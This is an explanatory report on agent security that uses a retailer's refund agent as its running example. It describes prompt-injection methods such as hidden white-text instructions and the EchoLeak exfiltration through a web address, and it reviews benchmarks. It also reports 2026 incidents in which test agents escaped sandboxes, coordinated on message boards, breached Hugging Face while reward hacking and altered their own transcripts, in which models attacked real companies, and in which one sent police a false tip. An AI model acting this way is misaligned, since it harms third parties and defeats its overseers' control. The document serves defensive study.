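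OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, its auto-review feature has a separate agent assess the request, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" in its documentation, because the sandbox's limits stay the same. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven, and only three of the seven rejections ended with a question to the user.

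| Product | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
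| Codex auto-review | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | Rejected 0.9% |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

Each company wrote its own tests, so these figures can't show which product is better. The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from actions an agent really attempted, but it represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

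Codex's low rejection rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had already approved, and users approve nearly everything. The rate mostly shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests that users have approved.

Automated approval still looks like a clear improvement over real users' approval habits. In the tester study, people stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Trębacz and colleagues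 warn that testers misled their automated reviewer into approving commands, and that it doesn't monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

The retailer couldn't copy either design unchanged. Both treat the user's messages as evidence of what the agent may do, which makes sense when the user is a developer working on her own project. The refund agent's messages come from strangers, and an email demanding $100 is no evidence that the retailer agreed to pay it. An automated approver for refunds would have to use the returns policy to decide what the agent may do, and treat the email as a claim to check.

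### How many organisations limit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. The figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, published by Illumio, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access.

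The 70% counts organisations that have handed over some decisions to agents, which could be as minor as sorting support tickets, so it doesn't show that most companies let agents act without limits. But since 51% can't audit every action, at least 21% have handed over decisions without being able to audit everything their agents do. When the question was vaguer, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems, so a general assurance from a security team is weak evidence. Although 69% agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, only a quarter named a defined list of permitted actions among their two main controls.

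A survey by another vendor, Cequence, which sells security software for agents, found a similar gap: 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% provisioned them with least privilege. According to TechInformed, the survey covered 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that agents had write access to email at 40% of organisations and to identity providers at 8%. Even the smaller figure is concerning, because identity providers control logins, and an agent with write access to one may be able to give itself more access.

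Some companies may be growing more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The drop could easily reflect who answered, so more surveys are needed to establish a trend.

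### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has started to work out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, draft, February 2026) proposes a project that would link each action to the agent that took it, and each agent to the person it acts for. The project would also produce a practice guide and examples built from commercial products. The candidate standards include OAuth, which governs how systems issue and use access tokens; SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts.

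In the draft, NIST asks for help with problems that these standards don't settle. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Another is what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user may be entitled to each piece but not to the combination. NIST also asks how to bind an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it.

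The comment period closed on April 2. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of NIST blog posts on agent identity in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued it on October 27. Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines matter for agents because anyone who steals an agent's token can act as the agent until the token expires or someone revokes it.

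The project's first phase covers agents that an organisation runs itself and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It could help the retailer manage its refund agent, but not the shopping agents that customers might send to request refunds.

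## Tools and untrusted content

An agent uses its permissions through tools. Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Of the refund agent's five tools, three read information, one moves money and one sends email. Coding agents usually also have a tool that runs code. This tool is much broader, because a single command can read a file, alter it and send it elsewhere.

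Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group, assesses a tool by the data it can access, what it can change and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. A tool's name may not make these capabilities clear. The software developer Simon Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that any tool that can request a web page can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain stolen information.

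Each tool's description and results go into the model's context, and the retailer doesn't control all of that text. The retailer wrote the refund tool's description, but an order record might include a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, so a stranger's words can reach the model through the retailer's own database.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

The model receives the retailer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email and the tool results as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness can mark where the email begins and ends, but those marks are also tokens. The model has learned to take them into account, but no software forces it to. Willison argues that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and that they can't reliably rank those instructions by source.

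Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over outside text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out.

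The refund agent can't ignore every instruction in an email either. "Please refund the kettle" and "please reply to my work address" are both instructions. The agent should act on the first if the returns policy allows it, and perhaps on the second after checking who is asking. It has to judge what the writer is entitled to request, and it can't do that from the wording alone.

Some injected instructions come from the model itself. According to Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its models in training had inserted instructions into the summaries that agents write when their context window fills up.

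### One refund, two causes

Suppose a customer has bought a $100 coat (order 4417) and a $12 scarf (order 4418). She might send an honest but unclear complaint, or she might ask an innocent question and hide an instruction below it in white text.

| Step | Honest complaint | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Email | She likes one item, but the other has a hole and she wants her money back | She asks when gloves will be in stock; hidden text tells the agent that the coat is torn and a manager has approved a refund |
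| Order lookup | Coat, $100; scarf, $12 | The same |
| Returns policy | Full refund on damaged goods within 30 days | The same |
| Earlier refunds | None | None |
| Model's choice | It assumes that the hole is in the coat | It follows the hidden text |
| Refund request | Order 4417, $100, "item damaged" | Order 4417, $100, "item damaged" |

The payment system receives the same request from the same account both times, and pays both times. The two log entries differ only in their timestamps, so someone reading the log could not tell which payment was fraudulent.

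The retailer needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. After the honest complaint, it should change the agent's instructions so that the agent asks which item is damaged. After the fraud, it should block the sender and search other emails for the same hidden text. If the retailer mistakes the fraud for a misreading, the sender can try again, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it accuses an honest customer.

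To tell the two apart, the retailer needs the email exactly as the model received it. A support worker who opens the second email in an ordinary mail program will see only a question about gloves. Finding the hidden text doesn't prove that it caused the refund, since the agent might have made the same choice without it. The retailer could rerun the agent on the email several times with the hidden text and several times without it, because a model doesn't always respond the same way. If the refund happens only when the text is there, the text is very probably the cause.

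*ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses a similar comparison. It contains 300 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same user request and scoring criteria, but one also contains a planted attack. An attack counts as fully successful only if system records show the forbidden effect and there is a traceable path to it from the planted text.

### Untrusted input, private data and the power to act

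Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for spotting agents that an attacker could use to steal data. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent and the external communication to get the data out, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea to cover other harm from prompt injection. Its three properties are that an agent can:

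- process untrustworthy inputs;
- access sensitive systems or private data;
- change state (such as by making a payment or deleting a file) or communicate externally.

Meta recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent be able to do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, Meta recommends that a person or another reliable check supervise it.

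The refund agent has all three. It couldn't serve customers without reading strangers' emails, and it couldn't tell who had bought what without access to order records. If it only drafted refunds for a person to approve, the retailer would again have to review 3,000 requests a day. Meta admits that some uses fit the rule badly, including background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

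The retailer could still narrow the third property by allowing the agent to reply only to the address on the order and to refund only the card used to pay for it. A stranger who asked about someone else's parcel would then get no answer, because the reply would go to the parcel's owner. But customers could still talk the agent into refunding their own orders.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked as "safe" the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state, although that combination can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads the web and posts to a company's public page could publish whatever an attacker wants. Meta could reply that the page is a sensitive system, but then almost anything worth changing would be sensitive, and few useful agents would count as safe.

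The rule is much less useful for accidents, as the table shows. The examples are inferences from the three properties.

| What the agent has | What a planted instruction could do | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Distort the answer a user reads | Give the user a wrong answer |
| Untrusted input and power to act | Publish an attacker's message | Publish a false price |
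| Private data and power to act | Little, unless someone tampers with a trusted source | Delete the data or send it to the wrong person |
| All three | Steal data or money | Lose the same data or money without a thief |

An agent with no untrusted input can still delete a database. Meta's examples of permitted designs include a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only filtered, trusted material. The Claude Code agent that tried to alter a live production database had similar access, and Anthropic attributed the attempt to overeagerness, not an attacker. Meta says that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements rather than replaces least privilege.

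Filtering out untrusted input protects mainly against attacks, while limiting an agent's access and actions also protects against mistakes. If an organisation can restrict any of the three without making the agent useless, it is usually better to start with access or actions.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which began when the attacker emailed disguised instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and internal material into the model's context. The model followed the instructions and put internal data into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically requested that address, which sent the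 data to the attacker's server.

Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but the program that displayed its answers could communicate externally. Someone who checked only Copilot's list of tools might have missed this, so anyone applying the three-property rule has to look at the software around the agent as well as its tools.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. That seems too strong, because researchers only demonstrated the attack, and Willison lists similar findings against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products, going back to April 2023. The paper's title more narrowly calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" case. The employee didn't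 have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question.

The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), calls the flaw an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which describes the result, not the cause. An assistant with the same access could also disclose information by accident, for example by quoting an internal price list in a draft reply to a customer. Willison reports that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the route through which data leaves. The model remains just as easy to mislead, but the fix can also stop accidental leaks by that route.

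### Tools from other companies

The retailer would probably get some of its agent's tools from other companies. It might use a courier's parcel tracking and a software company's email, and connect both through the Model Context Protocol. Willison warns that the protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and tools that are harmless separately can together give an agent all three dangerous properties. A vendor can secure its own tool, but not a combination that its customer assembles. A single connector can sometimes provide all three properties. One for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, could read comments that anyone can post, open private code and publish changes.

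Attackers can use a tool to mislead an agent even if the agent never calls it. Kim and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in a tool's name or description, which the harness may show the model on every run. The tool's code can be malicious too. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plugin that, when triggered by certain prompts, uses the agent's privileges to take unauthorised actions. Attackers can also take over an honest supplier's service, or exploit ordinary bugs. Dehghantanha cites research that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks that would let an attacker run code remotely.

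Honest suppliers can also cause accidents. Suppose the courier switches its dates from day-first to month-first without telling anyone. A parcel that arrived on April 3 now appears as 04/03, which the agent reads as March 4. When the customer complains on April 10, the agent calculates that 37 days have passed and refuses a valid return. An attacker who controlled the courier's service could put an instruction in the same field. The retailer could block the instruction by checking that the field contains a real date, but this check would miss the mix-up because 04/03 is a valid date in both formats.

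The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers offer directories of vetted tools, while still letting customers add their own. Customers can test the tools they add in a sandbox before giving them real data. These checks are sensible, but a review covers only the version the reviewer saw. A supplier that runs the tool on its own servers can later change the tool's description or results, so the retailer would need to repeat its checks after updates.

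### Tests with and without an attacker

Many benchmarks for agents focus on either attacks or mistakes. *OSGuard* (2026), for example, gives computer-use agents only benign instructions, whereas the earlier OS-Harm includes malicious requests and prompt injection. Including both kinds of task in one environment makes it easier to see whether a model that resists attackers also makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

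*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 tasks, giving them a web browser, files, a command line and a chat tool for talking to simulated colleagues and customers. A script checked each run for damage such as a deleted file, and a language model judged the agent's behaviour. Among runs in which the agent got far enough to do harm, the language model judged the behaviour unsafe in 49% with Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate of the seven models tested, and 73% with o3-mini, the highest.

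The models behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks where the user meant well and nobody else was involved, and in 45% to 69% of tasks where a simulated colleague or customer tried to manipulate the agent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with openly malicious users but in 85.7% with well-meaning ones, so its ability to refuse bad requests did little to prevent mistakes. In one task similar to the retailer's case, customers persuaded models to approve large discounts that nobody had authorised.

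Rates of unsafe behavior were highest for compromises of computer security, at 72% to 86%, and lowest overall for spreading malicious content, which models learned long ago to refuse. Tasks that used the browser had higher rates (59% to 75%) than those that used chat (45% to 70%).

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because all seven models date from 2025 or earlier. They may also have been too low at the time. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, human reviewers rated 71.7% unsafe, while the language-model judge rated only 35.9% unsafe.

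*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 716 programming tasks, each in its own copy of a software project. In 289 tasks, someone had planted malicious instructions in the project's files or in tool results. Another 186 had no attacker but offered a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. The other 241 contained a warning, perhaps in a README file, which showed that an ordinary-looking request was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model did harm, leaving out those in which it failed to do the task or refused unnecessarily.

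| Model | Planted instructions | Dangerous shortcut, no attacker | Warning in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |
| All 13 models | 70.1% | 68.3% | 82.5% |

Every task contained a trap, so agents doing ordinary work would cause harm far less often. The researchers also decided how tempting to make each trap, so the similar totals for the first two columns don't show that attacks and accidents are equally common. The comparison between models is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 did harm much less often than GPT-5.4 when there were planted instructions, but about as often when there was no attacker. Its better resistance to attacks evidently didn't make it more careful in general. Hu and colleagues attributed 47.7% of the harmful runs to misunderstanding the task and 25.4% to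 following injected instructions.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had both scored 0% on two earlier injection benchmarks, where lower is better, so those scores poorly predicted how the models would treat hostile text in project files. Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5 resisted every browser attack in Anthropic's tests, but that is weak evidence of whether it would reset a database unnecessarily.

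Agents also act unsafely much more often when they have no safe way to do what the user asked. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), the most advanced models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when a safe route existed and in 26.8% to 40.0% when none did. All 20 models showed the same pattern, and it held across 408 matched pairs of cases. The refund agent has no safe way to comply when a customer demands money that the policy doesn't allow. A tool for passing the case to a member of staff might help, because the agent could then do something other than pay or refuse.

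In the ActBench tests, attacks succeeded 10.1% to 94.4% of the time across 15 models in the same harness, and 73.7% to 94.4% of the time across six agent products using the same model. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. However, both ranges have the same maximum, which suggests that Yao and colleagues compared the harnesses using the most vulnerable model, and a good harness might make more difference with a less vulnerable one. They also revised their attacks repeatedly to make them more effective, so the rates reflect what a determined attacker could achieve.

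A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that an agent is incompetent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in WASP, a test of web agents, agents often started to follow an attacker's instructions but couldn't finish the job. WASP's developers called this "security by incompetence". An agent that refused every refund would also be very hard to defraud, but it would be useless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends reporting attack results together with performance on ordinary tasks, the versions of the model and harness, and the agent's permissions. The retailer could run the same few hundred emails with and without planted text, and count the refunds the agent wrongly paid and the valid ones it failed to pay.

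## Model-testing incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of several real organisations. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, for which the companies had removed safeguards that are present in the versions customers use. The incidents therefore show what agents can do under those conditions, not how often deployed agents fail. Deployed agents may be much less likely to attack systems. In preliminary experiments after its incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the harness and standing instructions from its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during one of these tests more than a hundredfold.

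### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's research agents normally ran in sandboxes that restricted their internet access, but many shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and left their own, which turned the service into a message board. (If the retailer ran 20 copies of its refund agent, the copies could leave each other messages in the comments field on customer records.) By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

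The next warning came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network, and responders traced it to the test. They found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. Perhaps the alert seemed less alarming because a hacking test is expected to produce suspicious activity.

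Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. Responders investigated on July 5 and found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, by the end of the next day, had blocked the routes it knew about. Responders had found the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

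Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and set up a new message board the same day. Some were instances of an internal research model that had been in training while the earlier board was in use, so repairing the service had not removed whatever the model had learned from that board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials that other people had exposed online. They ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

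On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested that the attacker had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted open one. It reported the incident to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

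The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Investigators connected the activity to the breach on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI stopped the test and publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

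OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The June 27 alert is the clearest example, because it came two weeks before the breach and responders had already identified the test, the service and the message board. A separate set of agent actions inside OpenAI triggered the alert that finally exposed the connection, and without them the company might have taken longer to find it.

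### How many agents took part

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its protections against hacking switched off.

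Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but would help the other agents. Agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, so the high participation rate doesn't prove that the board turned well-behaved agents into attackers.

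OpenAI calls their behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a good result by a route the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded, somewhat differently, that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents had found another way to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

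OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from July 7 or later. The investigation didn't cover the first message board in May, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI responded. METR therefore didn't independently check the decisions described above, and the description of them relies on OpenAI's own account. METR also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

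The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts. The counts are probably more reliable than the conclusions about motive. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board.

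### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three cases on July 30, and the company found a fourth in August. All four occurred in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

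| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Took data from the real company and, in one run, deleted a user's account | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model could reach a public registry of software packages | Published a malicious package, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | No; it kept describing the internet as simulated |
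| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into unrelated systems that it found while looking for the target | Yes, after it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information | No; it tried to give up eight times, then continued until it ran out of tokens |

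The damage was smaller than in OpenAI's case. Fifteen systems ran the malicious package, but Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence.

However, these incidents went unnoticed for much longer. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked its victim in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations affected by the other three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. An agent that gets in with a weak password may attract little attention, whereas OpenAI's agents overloaded a service.

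### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been following their instructions but mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise, because they had been told there was no internet access. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

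Anthropic published a longer assessment in September. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called it one of the year's more uncomfortable self-assessments by a major AI company. Anthropic still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blamed the models. It said they had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company admitted that its first explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

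The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its steps. Some of this gap is expected, because the original model's instructions described a simulation and the copies saw each result without those instructions. But the model also reinterpreted strong contrary evidence. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

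To test for recklessness, Anthropic edited the transcript and let the model continue from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When the transcript contained stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. These results are hard to reconcile with the July explanation, which implies that the model should have become more cautious when it doubted the simulation.

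A reminder about which systems were in scope worked well only if it was recent. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. A rule at the top of the instructions for the retailer's refund agent may therefore work less well late in a long run.

Further replays also weakened the encouraging evidence about the internal research model. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck. However, when Anthropic gave the model a working way to abandon the task without penalty, it always quit soon after losing its target.

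In a simulated version of Mythos 5's exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true, so it's unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

### Signs of missing authorisation

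Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic interrupted its transcript to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But it also claimed 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system, apparently because it could reach the system from the exercise and the names matched. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that it had no authorisation.

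Anthropic then replayed parts of the attack with different pieces of information added. The table shows how often the model acted against the real company.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A domain record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
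| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already believed it was. Signs that the model lacked permission reduced the attacks by two-thirds or stopped them altogether. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version, few enough that a true attack rate of about 6% could plausibly produce no attacks.

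Given this result, the retailer's order lookup could return a clear message, such as "this order belongs to another customer", when the agent requests the wrong record. The lookup would still need its own access check, because the model in Anthropic's test read data in about a fifth of replays despite the notice. A model that responds to statements about authorisation might also respond to false ones, such as the hidden line about a manager's approval in the fraudulent refund email.

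### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), these included exploiting flaws on outside servers and working around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

In the best-known case, which did not involve hacking, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending information to the police. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer, and asked the police to get in touch.

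The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Philadelphia police still objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The public learned of the tip almost 12 weeks after the model sent it. Anthropic responded to its findings by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

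Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about lists of forbidden actions applies. If the harness had blocked all form submissions except on approved test sites, the tip would not have reached the police, whatever the model wrote. But the gap in the instructions doesn't fully excuse the model, since a person with the same instructions would probably have known not to invent evidence about a murder.

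### An intrusion and a misaligned model

Hugging Face described an intruder that stole credentials and moved through its servers, while OpenAI described misaligned behaviour in its own models, with no person directing the attack. Both descriptions were accurate. The breach began as a safety failure at OpenAI and became a security incident at Hugging Face. Hugging Face couldn't have known this before July 20, but it first had to close the flaws and replace the stolen credentials whether the agents belonged to a criminal or to a company running a test.

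Both faulty isolation and the models' conduct contributed to these incidents. Anthropic's models could not have reached their victims if the exercises had been offline as intended. But internet access didn't force them to attack anyone, and Opus 4.7 stopped when it received a clear prohibition, though it still had the same access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that a misconfiguration can't explain, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Isolation is also hard to restore when a capable model is looking for a way out. OpenAI finished repairing its package service on July 6, and its agents were back on the internet two days later.

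## What to record about an agent's actions

When the retailer finds that its agent has wrongly paid out $100, an investigator needs to know who asked for the refund, which version of the agent acted, what authority it had, what it had read, what it did, what changed as a result, and whether any control intervened. The retailer should record all of this, and it has to decide to do so before anything goes wrong, because nobody can recover an email or a permission setting that it didn't keep.

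Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, points out that a least-privilege policy doesn't prove that an agent had only the permissions it needed at the time of an incident. Investigators need a record of the permissions in force at that moment and the version of the rules that allowed the action. Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, also recommends that separate policy software make and record each decision to allow an action. If the model did this itself, the only evidence of permission might be a statement in the model's own output.

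### Working back from possible causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from what can cause an incident. They borrow from aviation, where investigators look beyond a pilot's error to the supervision and company practices behind it. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- system factors, which stay the same from one run to the next, such as the model's training, its standing instructions and the harness;
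- contextual factors, which belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a planted instruction;
- cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to observe, understand, decide or act correctly (the term describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply that models think as people do).

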